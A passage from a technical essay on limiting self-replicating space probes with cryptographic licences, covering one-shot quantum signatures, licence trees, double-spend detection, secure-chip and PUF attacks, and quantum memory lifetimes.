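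A real probe would have to carry the three functions as software. A parent that could read A_y and b_y from the code could calculate as many points in S_y as it wanted. The second stage therefore scrambles the programs with indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs compute the same function, this technique guarantees that nobody can feasibly tell which of them a scrambled program came from. Shmueli and Zhandry prove that one-shot signatures exist if:

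- indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, and secure even against attackers with a very large ("sub-exponential") amount of computing time
- one-way functions exist with the same strength
- nobody can efficiently solve the "learning with errors" problem, which is to recover a secret from linear equations that contain small random errors.

The earlier construction by Amos and colleagues divided the whole space of inputs into cosets that had to point in different directions without overlapping. This made the cosets closely related and hard to analyse. Shmueli and Zhandry's new construction avoids both difficulties by choosing each coset independently and placing it in a separate space, so the cosets do not have to fit together.

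The other difficulty is that the 2020 proof used a technique that generally gives weak results for problems whose answers are very easy to check. A collision is easy to check because it consists of only two inputs. Shmueli and Zhandry think this technique is unlikely to repair the proof. They show instead that breaking their scheme would be at least as hard as finding collisions in random functions that give each output for exactly two inputs. Other researchers had already proved by a different method that finding such collisions is hard.

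### Smaller keys

The first secure construction needed very large keys. Cryptographers measure key size against a security parameter λ, chosen so that an attack would take about 2^λ steps. Huang and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme*, calculate that following the original construction literally would take on the order of λ¹² qubits per signing key. A more careful analysis reduces the estimate to λ⁴.

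The earlier scheme needs so many qubits largely because it signs one bit at a time, with separate quantum states for each. Huang and Vaikuntanathan's scheme, which first appeared in October 2025, signs a whole message with a single key of about λ² qubits. It also always produces a signature, whereas the earlier scheme has a very small chance of failing. This would matter for a probe, since a failed attempt could use up its only key.

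A month later, Shmueli and Zhandry reduced the key size to about λ qubits when the three functions are oracles, and to λ or λ² when they are obfuscated programs, depending on the assumptions. Their signer measures all the message bits at once, keeps the roughly half that come out right, and corrects the others in parallel. Key size must grow at least in proportion to λ, because an attacker could find a shorter key by trying every possibility.

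The table shows the difference for λ = 128 when the functions are oracles. The figures omit constant factors, so they indicate only the scale.

| Scheme | Growth of signing key | Qubits at λ = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| First construction, as Huang and Vaikuntanathan count it | λ⁴ | 268,435,456 |
| First construction, as Shmueli and Zhandry count it | λ³ | 2,097,152 |
| Huang and Vaikuntanathan | λ² | 16,384 |
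| Shmueli and Zhandry's later scheme | λ | 128 |

The two pairs of researchers disagree about the size of the first construction, but either way the improvement is large. They have since combined their work in a paper that *Quantum Fire with Delegated Cloning* (Chatterjee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) credits with further gains.

### How far these schemes are from use

In June 2026 Muraleedharan and colleagues, of the companies BTQ Technologies and QPerfect, published quantum circuits for generating keys, signing and verifying. Earlier papers had described these steps mathematically without working out the individual quantum operations. The number of operations grows roughly as the cube of n, the main size parameter, which is manageable for a large quantum computer.

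However, the circuits leave out the obfuscation. Muraleedharan and colleagues describe the methods with good security proofs as "largely impractical". With the most efficient one, the scrambled program's size grows only slightly faster than in proportion to the original's, but the result is still too large for their circuits. Faster methods, which disguise a circuit with dummy operations, have no comparable proofs, and other researchers have already attacked them with machine learning.

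Without obfuscation, the scheme does not stop a dishonest signer. Muraleedharan and colleagues remove the permutation Π to reduce computation. Anyone who knows a public key y can then produce another signing key for it by starting the key generation from y instead of from all the inputs. They propose to prevent this by obfuscating that step as well. Until someone can do so, a parent running these circuits could copy its key as often as it wanted.

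Shmueli and Zhandry leave open whether obfuscation can be avoided. There are other candidates for quantum lightning, a weaker tool whose states even their maker cannot duplicate, but none of these candidates seems able to produce signatures made of ordinary bits.

A one-shot licence would therefore need practical obfuscation, a large and reliable quantum computer in every probe that reproduces, and a quantum memory that could preserve the key until the probe used it, possibly for decades. Nobody has built such a system. A civilization that could build self-replicating starships might also have good quantum computers, but the licence's security would still depend on its mathematical assumptions being true.

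Whoever generates the common reference string would also have to be trusted, because they would know the secrets inside its obfuscated programs and could use them to sign repeatedly. Amos and colleagues suggest that this party should destroy the secrets after publishing the string. The issuer is the obvious choice, since it can already create as many licences as it likes, but it would have to keep the secrets from reaching any probe.

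### A licence tree

No published scheme appears to use one-shot signatures to license probes, so the design below is an inference from schemes with other purposes. The closest are the "budget signatures" of Amos and colleagues and a tree of keys in Casper, Nehoran and Sattath (2026), *Conversable Quantum Fire in the Standard Model*. In that tree, each one-shot key signs two new public keys, which can each sign two more.

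For licences, let n be the largest number of daughters per parent and g the number of generations.

1. The issuer publishes the common reference string. Every verifier contains a copy of it, along with the issuer's public key.
2. The first probe generates a one-shot key pair (pk₀, |sk₀⟩). The issuer signs a licence with an ordinary signature, stating pk₀, n and g.
3. The parent builds up to n daughters. Once built, each daughter's verifier generates its own one-shot key pair and gives the public key to the parent.
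4. The parent signs a list of the daughters' public keys, which destroys its own signing key.
5. Each daughter checks the issuer's signature and the parent's. It also checks that the list has at most n keys, that its own key is one of them, and that its generation is no later than g. If so, it starts.
6. Each daughter signs one list for its own daughters in the same way, and passes on the licence and all the earlier lists.

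With n = 2 and g = 3, the tree can authorize at most 14 descendants.

| Generation | Lists signed | New probes authorized | Total descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

The general limit is n + n² + … + n^g. To authorize more than n daughters, a parent would need valid signatures on two different lists under one public key, which a one-shot signature prevents. Casper and colleagues use the same argument to show that no key in their tree can have more than two children.

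The limit on generations, g, is essential because a one-shot key controls only how many branches leave each point in the tree. Without g, a family with two daughters per parent could keep doubling forever without reusing a key.

This population also grows more slowly than Ellery's, because a parent cannot reproduce again after signing its list. With two daughters per parent, the tree has at most 16,382 descendants after 13 generations, compared with about 1.6 million probes in his design.

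An issuer that wanted to fix the total number of permits rather than the shape of the tree could combine the tree with a divided allowance. In a budget signature, a key with budget B signs two new public keys with budgets B₀ and B₁, where B₀ + B₁ ≤ B. The first probe in the earlier example could then divide its 12 permits only once, because signing the division would destroy its key. Restoring an old backup would not let it divide them again, because a backup of ordinary memory cannot contain a quantum key.

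Checking a long chain is feasible. In Huang and Vaikuntanathan's scheme based on obfuscated programs, a public key takes about λ⁴ bits, or 34 megabytes at λ = 128, ignoring constant factors. After 24 generations, the public keys along a single line of descent would total about 800 megabytes.

### Daughters with the same identity

The tree fails if a parent can give two daughters the same identity. Suppose it builds daughters A and B and signs a list of their public keys. It then builds a third daughter, C, and copies B's public key into C's memory. B and C both find this key in the list and accept the signature. The parent has used its signing key only once, but it could build a thousand more copies of B.

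The copies could not sign lists for daughters of their own. If two probes had working signing keys for the same public key, they could sign two different lists, which would break the one-shot guarantee. So at most one probe with B's identity could reproduce under the licence. The others would still have been built without authorization, and they would consume material like any other probe.

To prevent this, each daughter's verifier must generate its own key after the daughter is built and reject any key the parent supplies. The public key is the random result of a quantum measurement, so two daughters are extremely unlikely to get the same one.

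A fresh challenge is a simpler precaution. If the parent must sign each daughter's public key together with that daughter's challenge, C will not find its own challenge in the list and will refuse to start. Daughters in the last generation need only the challenge, because they will never sign a list, so the eight third-generation probes in the tree of 14 would not need quantum computers.

### One daughter at a time

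A parent that can sign only one list must choose all its daughters at once. If it signs for two and one is destroyed before starting, it cannot replace that daughter. It also cannot build one now and another a century later.

Amos and colleagues describe "ordered signatures", which could solve this problem. Each signature covers a message, a number that must be higher than the last one, and a new one-shot public key for the same signer. A parent could sign "daughter 1 of 2" with its first key and name its own next key in the same message, then use that key to sign "daughter 2 of 2". The list would have to mark the new key as the parent's, so that no daughter would accept it as a birth permission. The rising numbers serve the same purpose as the monotonic counter but don't require a trusted chip.

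A power failure would cause more trouble with a one-shot key than with TrInc's counter, which can produce the same signature again after a restart. If the parent measured its key and lost the result before storing it, it could not sign again with that key. It would lose the daughters on that list and, in an ordered scheme, any that were to follow. The failure would at least be safe, because it would reduce the number of births.

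One-shot keys also let a parent prove that it has stopped reproducing. It could sign an empty list, and anyone who received the signature would know that this key could never authorize a daughter. Goldin and Morimae use one-shot signatures for a similar purpose in encryption, where the holder of a key can publish a certificate showing that it can no longer issue new public keys.

One-shot keys give the issuer less flexibility. With ordinary signatures, it could radio a new licence to any probe without first waiting for a message. A new one-shot licence has to name a public key, which the probe must generate and report before the issuer can sign. For a probe 100 light years away, the exchange would take 200 years. The issuer could avoid the wait by including enough births in the original licence, but it would then have to choose the limit before launch.

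## The case for detecting reuse afterwards

Supplied chips, trusted counters and quantum keys are all meant to make it impossible to use a licence twice. A licensing scheme could instead accept that reuse is possible and detect it afterwards, much as banks accept that a customer can write a bad cheque and rely on knowing who wrote it. Each daughter would start as soon as it had a valid approval, and evidence of any reuse would reach it later. The parent would need no special hardware, and no daughter would wait for a reply from another star. This would work only if reuse were certain to be discovered and the discovery were still useful when it came.

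### Electronic cash that identifies the cheat

*Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) describes a digital coin that a shop can accept without calling the bank. A customer who spends a coin once stays anonymous, but if she spends it twice, the bank can work out her account number.

The method splits the account number u into two shares. The first is a random number a that the customer picks, and the second is a ⊕ u, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two strings of bits differ and 0 where they match. If u is 1011 and a is 0110, the second share is 1101. Either share alone looks random, but 0110 ⊕ 1101 gives back 1011.

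1. The customer prepares many such pairs, each with a different a, and seals the shares with one-way functions. The bank opens half the pairs, chosen at random, to check that they contain her real account number. It then signs the rest, which become the coin, in a disguised form that it will not recognize later.
2. When she spends the coin, the shop sends her a random challenge with one bit for each pair.
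3. For each pair, she reveals a if the bit is 1 and a ⊕ u if it is 0.
4. The shop checks the revealed shares against the signed coin and later sends everything to the bank.

If the customer spends the coin again, the second shop sends its own challenge. Wherever the two challenges differ, one shop has a and the other has a ⊕ u. The bank XORs these values to recover u, her account number. Finney's *Detecting Double Spending* explains that the shop can accept the coin because the bank will honour it even if it has already been spent, then sue the customer for the loss.

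With 20 challenge bits, the two challenges match about one time in a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). The bank then has two identical records, so it can detect the reuse but not identify who was responsible. If all 100 billion replications in Wiley's estimate involved a reuse, about 95,000 would go untraced. With a 128-bit challenge, even one untraced reuse would be unlikely.

A dishonest shop can also create a match on purpose. The customer tells the second shop what the first one asked, and the second shop reports the same challenge and answers. The bank can see that one of the shops is lying but not which. Chaum and colleagues prevent this by giving every shop a fixed string of challenge bits that differs from every other shop's in many places. To stop a customer from spending the same coin twice in one shop, either some of the bits must still be random or each shop must keep a list of coins.

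In the basic scheme, the bank could also frame an innocent customer, since it knows her account number. In the improved version, the customer hides extra random numbers in the pairs and signs a commitment to them. The bank sees half of these numbers when it checks the pairs, and can prove double-spending only by producing more than half of them.

### Keys that a second signature exposes

A stronger penalty is to expose the cheat's private key. Poettering and Stebila (2015), in *Double-authentication-preventing signatures*, designed signatures that do this, with a view to the companies that certify which public key belongs to which website. A government that wanted to eavesdrop on a site's visitors might order such a company to certify a second key for the site. With these signatures, the company could argue in court that obeying would expose its own private key and destroy its business.

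Each signature covers a subject, such as the website's name, and a message, such as its key. Anyone who sees signatures on two different messages for the same subject can recover the private key. The scheme uses square roots modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Ignoring signs, each square modulo n has two square roots of recognizably different types. Finding them is infeasible without the primes.

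Take n = 21. The number 4 has the roots 2 and 5, because 5² = 25 leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone who knows both can find the primes by taking greatest common divisors:

gcd(21, 5 − 2) = 3 and gcd(21, 5 + 2) = 7.

The public key contains n, and the private key is the pair of primes. A hash function turns the subject into a list of squares, 160 of them in the implementation that Poettering and Stebila tested. The signer reveals one root of each square, and the bits of a hash of the message determine which type of root. A second message for the same subject has a different hash, so for at least one square the signer reveals the other type. As with the electronic coin, the two answers together reveal a secret that neither reveals alone, in this case the private key.

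With a 2,048-bit n, signing took about a second and a half and each signature was 40 kilobytes. That would be a small burden for a starship. But exposure is guaranteed only if the signer generated the key properly. A verifier that doesn't trust the signer would also need proof that the key has the right form.

### Two daughters under one licence

Suppose a parent uses licence 4711, which permits one birth, to start daughters A and B. In a version of Chaum's scheme, the licence would contain pairs of shares that hide the parent's identity. Each daughter's fresh challenge would open one share in each pair, and anyone who later received both records could identify the parent. If the parent had sent copies of the licence to other stars, the shares would still identify the parent, because nobody else could use the licence without those shares.

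Another reason the challenges would need to be long is that a parent could restart a new daughter's verifier until it generated the challenge that an earlier daughter had used. With 20-bit challenges this would take about a million restarts, which a machine could manage given time, but with 128-bit challenges it would take too many to be feasible.

With key-exposing signatures, the subject would be the licence number and the message would be the daughter's challenge. The parent would sign (4711, N₁) for A and (4711, N₂) for B, and the two signatures together would reveal its private key. If a licence allowed three births, the subject could include a use number from 1 to 3, so a fourth birth would have to repeat a number. A 2018 conference paper listed by the research project Prismacloud extends the signatures themselves beyond two messages.

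In *Liar, Liar, Coins on Fire!*, Ruffing, Kate and Schröder describe a payment system that works almost exactly like this. A bus company's buses have poor internet connections and compare records only at night, so a passenger could use the same credit on two buses in one day. Each bus therefore generates a fresh nonce, and the passenger signs it together with her account's current revision number. If she uses the same revision number twice, the company can calculate her private key that night. It then takes her deposit and blacklists her.

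But a probe's licence usually names the parent's public key already, and the issuer has no reason to keep the parent anonymous. Two ordinary signatures on different challenges for the same single-birth licence are then sufficient evidence of reuse. Some blockchain protocols use this kind of evidence. Gramoli (2025) describes Polygraph, a 2019 protocol that lets every participant obtain undeniable proof of which computers tried to make the others disagree.

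Exposing the key could make matters worse. Losing its key ends a certificate company's business, but when an issuer is trying to limit births, a published key would let any parent with a copy of licence 4711 sign for as many daughters as it liked. Verifiers that had not yet heard of the exposure would accept them. Ordinary signatures therefore seem better here, unless the exposed key triggers some penalty that ordinary evidence could not.

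### What a probe has to lose

Kent considers detecting reuse of his digital tokens after the fact and finds that this deters fraud in some situations but not all. A bank may be unable to reverse a fraudulent payment if the customer's agents have already consumed or traded what they bought, or disappeared with it. Each agent may also claim not to have known what the others were doing. A customer who wants to sabotage the financial system may not care whether anyone finds out.

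All of these objections also apply to probes. Once a probe has been built from an asteroid, the process is hard to reverse. A parent that restarted from an old backup would have no record of having used the licence before. A saboteur who wanted uncontrolled replication would regard the extra daughters as a success, even if someone could prove who had authorized them.

Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* is about participants who cheat only if they expect to get away with it. Its protocols guarantee that honest participants catch any attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability ε, called the deterrence factor. Aumann and Lindell stress that this guarantee does not stop a participant who decides to cheat anyway.

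In the simplest case, a parent that gains G from an extra daughter and loses L if caught has no reason to reuse a licence when

εL > G.

Good signatures and reliable broadcasts could bring ε close to 1, but this makes no difference if L is zero. Payment systems can make L large because customers have money, reputations and legal obligations. Ruffing and colleagues point out that a private key must be worth something, or its owner has no reason to keep it secret. They attach it to a deposit of bitcoins that the owner cannot withdraw before a set date, so a cheat can't empty the account first. But the deposit is recorded on Bitcoin's blockchain, which is the kind of shared record an interstellar scheme is meant to avoid.

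The nearest equivalent to a deposit for a probe would be its unused permits, or licences that the issuer has promised to send. The issuer can withhold future licences without consulting anyone. But a parent that can reuse one licence doesn't need more, and a parent on its last permit has no deposit left to lose. Penalties also have no effect on a software fault, because they deter reuse only if something in the probe considers them before acting. A parent restored from an old backup has no reason to do so.

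Accidents are a particular problem for key-exposing signatures because, as Poettering and Stebila acknowledge, a second signature exposes the key even if it was made by mistake. Honest signers must therefore keep a reliable list of the subjects they have signed. A rollback could erase recent entries from a parent probe's list unless the probe had a monotonic counter, which would prevent reuse anyway.

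Reducing G is more promising. If extra daughters stopped working once evidence of the reuse reached them, a parent would gain little by authorizing them. Stopping them would also limit the damage from accidents, because it doesn't depend on what the parent wants.

### What the daughters could do

A daughter already has half of the evidence of reuse: the approval that let it start. If every new daughter broadcast its own approval, daughter A would have proof as soon as it received B's. A would only have to compare each incoming approval with those in its own line of descent, perhaps a few dozen. It could discard any that did not conflict, rather than store the records of billions of other births.

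The simplest response is for both daughters to shut down. Sparing the earlier daughter would not work in general, because the two births may be spacelike separated, in which case observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which came first. A rule based on the approvals themselves would avoid this problem. For example, the daughter with the lower challenge could continue and the other stop, so that one licence would still produce one surviving daughter.

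A milder response is possible when allowances are divided. When the first probe in the earlier example divided its 12 permits twice, it started four daughters with 5 permits each. The 4 births used 4 of the original 12 permits, which leaves 8, or 2 for each daughter. Once each daughter sees both divisions, it could cancel 3 of its 5 permits, and the births and remaining permits would again total 12. This works only if the daughters haven't yet spent the permits they should cancel. A third conflicting division would require another reduction.

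Any rule that shuts down a line of probes on evidence of reuse could also be abused. Someone who obtained an old parent's private key could sign a second approval centuries later and disable all its legitimate descendants. Key-exposing signatures would make this easy after a single reuse, because everyone who saw the evidence could forge more evidence against the parent's other daughters. The issuer could set a time limit, after which a birth was final and daughters ignored conflicting approvals. But with a limit of 100 years, two uses more than 100 light years apart would both become final.

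### The race between warning and expansion

Suppose parents at two stars 10 light years apart use the same licence at the same time. A daughter at the first star leaves at once, directly away from the second, while the daughter at the second star broadcasts its approval. Let D be the distance between the uses in light years and v the departing probe's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. After t years the signal has travelled t light years and the probe is D + vt light years from the second star. The signal catches up when t = D + vt, so

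t = D ÷ (1 − v).

If the probe travels at a tenth of light speed, the warning catches it after about 11 years, when it has covered only 1.1 light years and is still decades from the nearest star. If the probe travels at nine tenths of light speed, the warning takes 100 years and catches it 90 light years out.

A warning travelling at light speed always overtakes the unauthorized line eventually, so what matters is how much the line can do first. The stars that a nonstop probe could reach before the warning lie within a sphere of radius vD/(1 − v²). The table gives the expected number of these stars at the local density of 0.004 stars per cubic light year.

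| Distance between uses (light years) | Probe speed (fraction of light speed) | Years until warning | Light years covered | Stars within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 | fewer than 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 111 | 11 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,111 | 111 | 17,000 |

Detection is much less effective against copies that have travelled a long way, because the number of stars grows with the cube of the distance between the uses. The table overstates the danger from fast probes because they must stop to reproduce. Suppose a probe travels at nine tenths of light speed between stars 4.25 light years apart and spends two years at each one building a daughter. The warning would catch it after 28 years, 18 light years out, just after its fourth stop. If every descendant did the same, there would be at most 16 probes by then.

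For slow probes, the greater danger is a daughter that stays where it is, because the warning still takes ten years to reach it. If the daughter and its descendants each made a copy every two years, reusing licences as the parent had, there could be 32 probes by the time the warning arrived.

A designer could close this gap by requiring every daughter to travel to another star before reproducing, so that the flight serves as a waiting period. At a tenth of light speed, the flight to the next star would take 42.5 years. By the time it arrived, a daughter travelling in any direction would have received news of any simultaneous use within about 38 light years of its starting point. It could stop before building anything, and it would have lost no time compared with an honest probe, whereas checking with a distant register before each birth adds a round trip. At nine tenths of light speed, the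 rule would cover less than half a light year, so it would catch almost no reuse.

If the second use comes later than the first, news of it also reaches the first daughter later. In the 10-light-year example, a five-year delay would lengthen the wait for a warning at a tenth of light speed from 11 years to nearly 17. But news of the first use would reach the second daughter five years sooner, so at least one of the two lines would always receive an early warning.

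### Broadcasting, listening and obeying

These times assume that every birth produces a broadcast. The parent can't be relied on to send one, so the daughter's verifier would have to send it before letting the daughter start. The broadcast must go in every direction, because the sender does not know where the other daughters are. A signal is also 100 times weaker at 100 light years from its source than at 10, so the longer a warning takes to catch up with a fast probe, the harder it is to detect.

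The descendants must also listen for reports of conflicts, including during flight. Receivers would have to allow for the drop in signal frequency, which is to less than a quarter of the original for a probe receding at nine tenths of light speed. If a daughter has heard of no conflict, that does not prove its parent never reused a licence, because the daughter's antenna may be broken. Waiting for reports from every system would bring back the delays of a shared record.

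Finally, the descendants must shut down when warned. Checking a licence at birth requires a verifier that works once, before the daughter starts, whereas stopping a probe a century later requires a working receiver and a verifier that still controls the probe. Every parent along the way must have built both correctly. If the parent left out the antenna, a warning will never reach the verifier, even if the verifier is intact and could authenticate it.

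## Can a self-replicating machine hold a part it cannot copy?

The counter protocol and the licence tree each need a part that the parent can use but can't duplicate or reset, whereas a register at home and a system of warnings can work even if the parent can copy everything it carries. The choice between these approaches therefore depends on whether such a part can exist inside a machine built to copy itself.

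Banks already rely on a similar part in payment cards, whose chips contain a secret key that the customer should not be able to read. However, a card expires after a few years, the bank can cancel it at once, and few customers have the laboratory equipment to attack the chip. A parent probe may have centuries to work on its chip, a cancellation from its issuer would take years to arrive by radio, and it carries a factory. If that factory can make chips, the parent can practise taking copies apart before it tries the chip that holds its licence.

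These advantages matter only if the parent, or someone controlling it, tries to defeat the chip. A simple counter is enough to stop a parent that would reuse a licence only because it restarted from an old backup.

### What counts as a copy

A parent might be able to do three different things with a secure chip.

- **Build another chip of the same type.** The new chip has its own private key, so it can't use a licence that names the old chip's public key.
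- **Reproduce one chip's exact state, including its private key.** Two chips could then each sign the counter's step from 0 to 1, for different daughters.
- **Restore a chip to an earlier state.** One chip could sign the step from 0 to 1, return to 0 and sign it again.

A parent can reuse a licence only by copying or restoring the chip's state. Copying does not require a second chip, because if the parent can extract the private key, ordinary software can sign in the chip's place.

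### Clones and imitations of PUFs

One common type of physically unclonable function (PUF) uses SRAM, a kind of memory. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and the resulting pattern differs from chip to chip.

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) physically cloned an SRAM PUF by editing a circuit to give the same response as the original, without recreating the original's manufacturing variations. The clone was a proof of concept, but they concluded that SRAM PUFs do not meet several requirements of an ideal PUF. Their result shows that a response can be reproduced afterwards even if nobody can manufacture it on purpose.

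An imitation can also be a computer program. Some PUFs accept a very large number of challenges, and an attacker who has seen enough challenges and responses can train a program to predict the rest. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) calls this a central threat to such devices. If each response is one bit and both values are equally common, guessing is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

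|accuracy − 0.5|.

An attack's accuracy alone is a poor measure of a PUF's security, because one PUF might be broken after a thousand observed responses and another only after a billion. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* therefore also counts the fewest observations an attack needs to reach a chosen accuracy. Against several supposedly harder designs, later neural networks needed fewer observations than earlier attacks and also worked on larger versions.

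An imperfect prediction can still pass, because a verifier must tolerate a few errors in a PUF's response from heat and ageing. Suppose the verifier accepts a 128-bit response with up to 12 wrong bits. A program that predicts each bit with 95 per cent accuracy would get about six wrong and usually pass. A PUF that must work for centuries may need a larger tolerance, which would also make it easier to imitate.

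Designers have responded with PUFs that are harder to learn. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) tested one with 32-bit challenges and responses. A simple machine-learning model made of decision trees fitted all the training examples, but it correctly predicted only 50.37 per cent of the bits in responses it had not seen, and never all 32 bits of a response.

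This result is encouraging but weak, because a different method might succeed where decision trees failed. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) warns that a new design can look secure only because nobody has yet developed an attack suited to it. Researchers have had years to refine their attacks on the older types.

Physical cloning is a more serious threat to a licence than a program that learns to imitate the PUF. In the counter protocol, the secure chip would use its PUF's response to recalculate a private key and would never release that response, so a learning program would have no examples to train on. But a parent that could read the response inside the chip could obtain the key from that one response.

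Two results would do much to settle the question for PUFs. One is a proof that any method of predicting a PUF's responses, including methods not yet invented, needs at least a certain number of observations. The other is a series of failed attempts to read and reproduce the response by laboratories with tools at least as good as those in the probe's factory. Such failures could never be conclusive, but one successful clone is enough to rule out the type of PUF involved.

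### Keys taken from secure processors

Many processors in cloud servers have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The processor signs a statement with a private key to show that it is genuine and to report what software it is running. The parent's secure chip relies on a key in the same way when it approves a daughter.

In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks on these processors, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both extract secrets and require physical access to the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the researchers used keys from TEE.fail to forge a statement containing nonsensical software measurements, and that it passed at Intel's highest level of trust. The equipment cost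 less than $1,000, far below Markov's estimate for reverse-engineering a chip, because the attackers did not have to take the chip apart.

The designers had relied on encryption to protect data in main memory, outside the processor. In the affected processors, identical data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, which *TEE Anchor* identifies as a major cause of both attacks. An earlier Intel design for consumer computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write. A remedy is therefore known, but it requires new hardware.

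Neither manufacturer treats the attack as a fault it must fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no mitigation. This position makes some sense in a guarded data centre, where strangers cannot reach the machines, but in a probe the untrusted party is the machine that houses the chip.

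Guards would not have stopped every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a May 2026 paper, reports that researchers used software alone, without physical access, to extract the root secret behind the identity key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The design depended on keeping that secret out of reach of outside programs.

For a licence, extracting the key would be as bad as cloning the chip. Suppose a parent with permission for three births copies its private key into ordinary memory. It can then sign the step from 0 to 1 for every daughter it builds, each time with that daughter's own challenge. The real counter never moves, and every verifier accepts the approval.

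These were general-purpose processors running large programs, so they are harder to design than a licence chip, which has one task and could keep its key and counter in a single package. The chip would not send secrets to outside memory, so TEE.fail and Battering RAM could not expose them there. The software attack is more worrying because it reached a secret inside the part of the processor responsible for security.

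### Rollback and tamper response

A secure chip can also fail without revealing its key, if someone can restore its earlier state. In 2016 the security researcher Sergei Skorobogatov showed this on an iPhone 5c, which limits how many times a user can guess the passcode. The phone kept its count of guesses in a memory chip that someone with the right tools could rewrite, so restoring the memory's earlier contents also restored the guesses already used.

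A probe should keep the counter, or at least the value that protects it, inside the same sealed chip as the key. The hash tree that Sarmenta and colleagues proposed works if its top value stays in the chip, because an old copy of the tree would no longer match that value. To reuse a licence, a parent would then have to rewrite the inside of the chip without damaging the key.

A defender can make the key harder to extract by adding tamper response, in which sensors detect an attempt to open the package and the chip erases its key. The parent can practise on chips it has built, but it has only one chip with its own key. If the attempt on that chip goes wrong, the parent loses its remaining permits.

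The sensors would need power throughout the flight, and they would have to distinguish intrusion from the effects of radiation, cold and ageing. A false alarm would end the parent's line of descent but would not cause extra births. A missed intrusion is more dangerous, and a parent that built the sensors would know exactly how they work.

### Counters in several chips

Another defence is to divide the trust among several chips in one probe. In 2017 Sinisa Matetic and colleagues proposed ROTE, in which processors store one another's counters so that restoring one machine to an earlier state does not roll back its counter. The chips in a probe could do the same without interstellar delays, because they would be a few centimetres apart.

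Suppose a probe has n secure chips, each with its own key and counter, and a daughter requires approvals from q of them for every use of the licence. Any two groups of q chips have at least 2q − n members in common. If a parent has broken f of the chips, it still can't approve two daughters with the same use number as long as

2q − n > f.

If five of the seven chips must approve each step, any two approving groups share at least three chips. Even if the parent has compromised two chips, at least one uncompromised chip belongs to both groups and will not sign the same step twice. Two chips could also fail from old age without stopping the probe. The rule resembles the secure broadcast in *AT2*, except that the chips acting as witnesses travel together.

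The protection is much weaker if all seven chips have the same design. An attack that works on one would probably work on the others, and the parent could perfect it on practice copies. Different designs would force the parent to develop several attacks, but its factory would then have to make several kinds of chip.

No test can prove that a secure chip will resist every attack for centuries. There would be some evidence of its security if it protected its key and count from attackers who had the full design, unlimited practice copies and the probe's own manufacturing tools. Current commercial server processors provide no such evidence, because their manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.

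### How long a quantum state lasts

A one-shot key cannot be copied if the scheme's mathematical assumptions hold, but it is a fragile quantum state and may not survive until it is needed. In the licence tree, a daughter machine generates its key soon after it is built and must preserve that key through a flight of 42.5 years, until the machine reproduces at the next star.

Sa, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-lived quantum memories with rare-earth ions doped in crystals*, review some of the longest storage times. They distinguish three measurements:

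- The spin coherence time is how long the magnetic states of the ions, called spins, keep the relationship between the parts of a superposition.
- The light storage time is how long a crystal can hold a pulse of ordinary light and release it with that relationship intact.
- The quantum storage time applies to signals as weak as a single photon, which are much easier to lose in noise.

The records come from europium ions in a crystal. A change ΔB in the magnetic field shifts the frequency of a spin by approximately

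S₁ΔB + ½S₂(ΔB)².

Experimenters choose a field at which S₁ is zero, so that small changes in the field have almost no effect. They then apply regular pulses that reverse the remaining drift, much as runners who all turn round at the same moment return to the start together. These methods gave a spin coherence time of about six hours. In 2025, Wang, Ren and colleagues claimed a longer time in *Nuclear Spins in a Solid Exceeding 10-Hour Coherence Times*, but Sa and colleagues cite that paper and still give six hours as the record.

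Trapped ions have reached a similar time. Pi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond-Ten-Hour Coherence in a Decoherence-Free Trapped-Ion Clock Qubit*, stored one qubit in a pair of ytterbium ions. The qubit's two values are 01 and 10, so a disturbance that affects both ions equally cancels out. Each ion alone lost its coherence in about eight seconds, but the pair had a coherence time of about 10.5 hours, with an uncertainty range of about 7 to 13 hours. This figure is extrapolated from runs of up to 1,600 seconds, the longest of which saw the signal fall by about 4 per cent.

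| Measurement | Longest time | How many times longer the flight is |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum storage in a crystal | 27.6 seconds | 49 million |
| Light storage in a crystal | 52.9 minutes | 420,000 |
| Spin coherence in a crystal | about 6 hours | 60,000 |
| Coherence of an ion pair | about 10.5 hours | 36,000 |

The coherence times are the fairest comparison for a probe, because a quantum computer could make the key in the same ions that store it, without converting it to light and back. Even these times are far shorter than the flight. The europium spins also change state by themselves within about 23 days at 2 kelvin, and the flight lasts about 675 times as long as that.

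Ions are more promising in principle. Pi and colleagues put the theoretical limit on coherence at millions of years if the ion's own emission of radiation is the only disturbance. The main problem in their experiment was that the two ions sometimes swapped places. They suggest that better equipment might extend coherence to months or longer.

A rough calculation shows how much of that potential a key would need. Suppose each qubit has a coherence time T, the qubits fail independently, and losing one ruins the key. The chance that all n qubits survive for t years is about

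e^(−nt/T).

A 128-qubit key needs a T of about 540,000 years to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a 42.5-year flight, which is within the theoretical limit. A 16,384-qubit key would need a T of about 70 million years, which may exceed that limit.

### Error correction without copying

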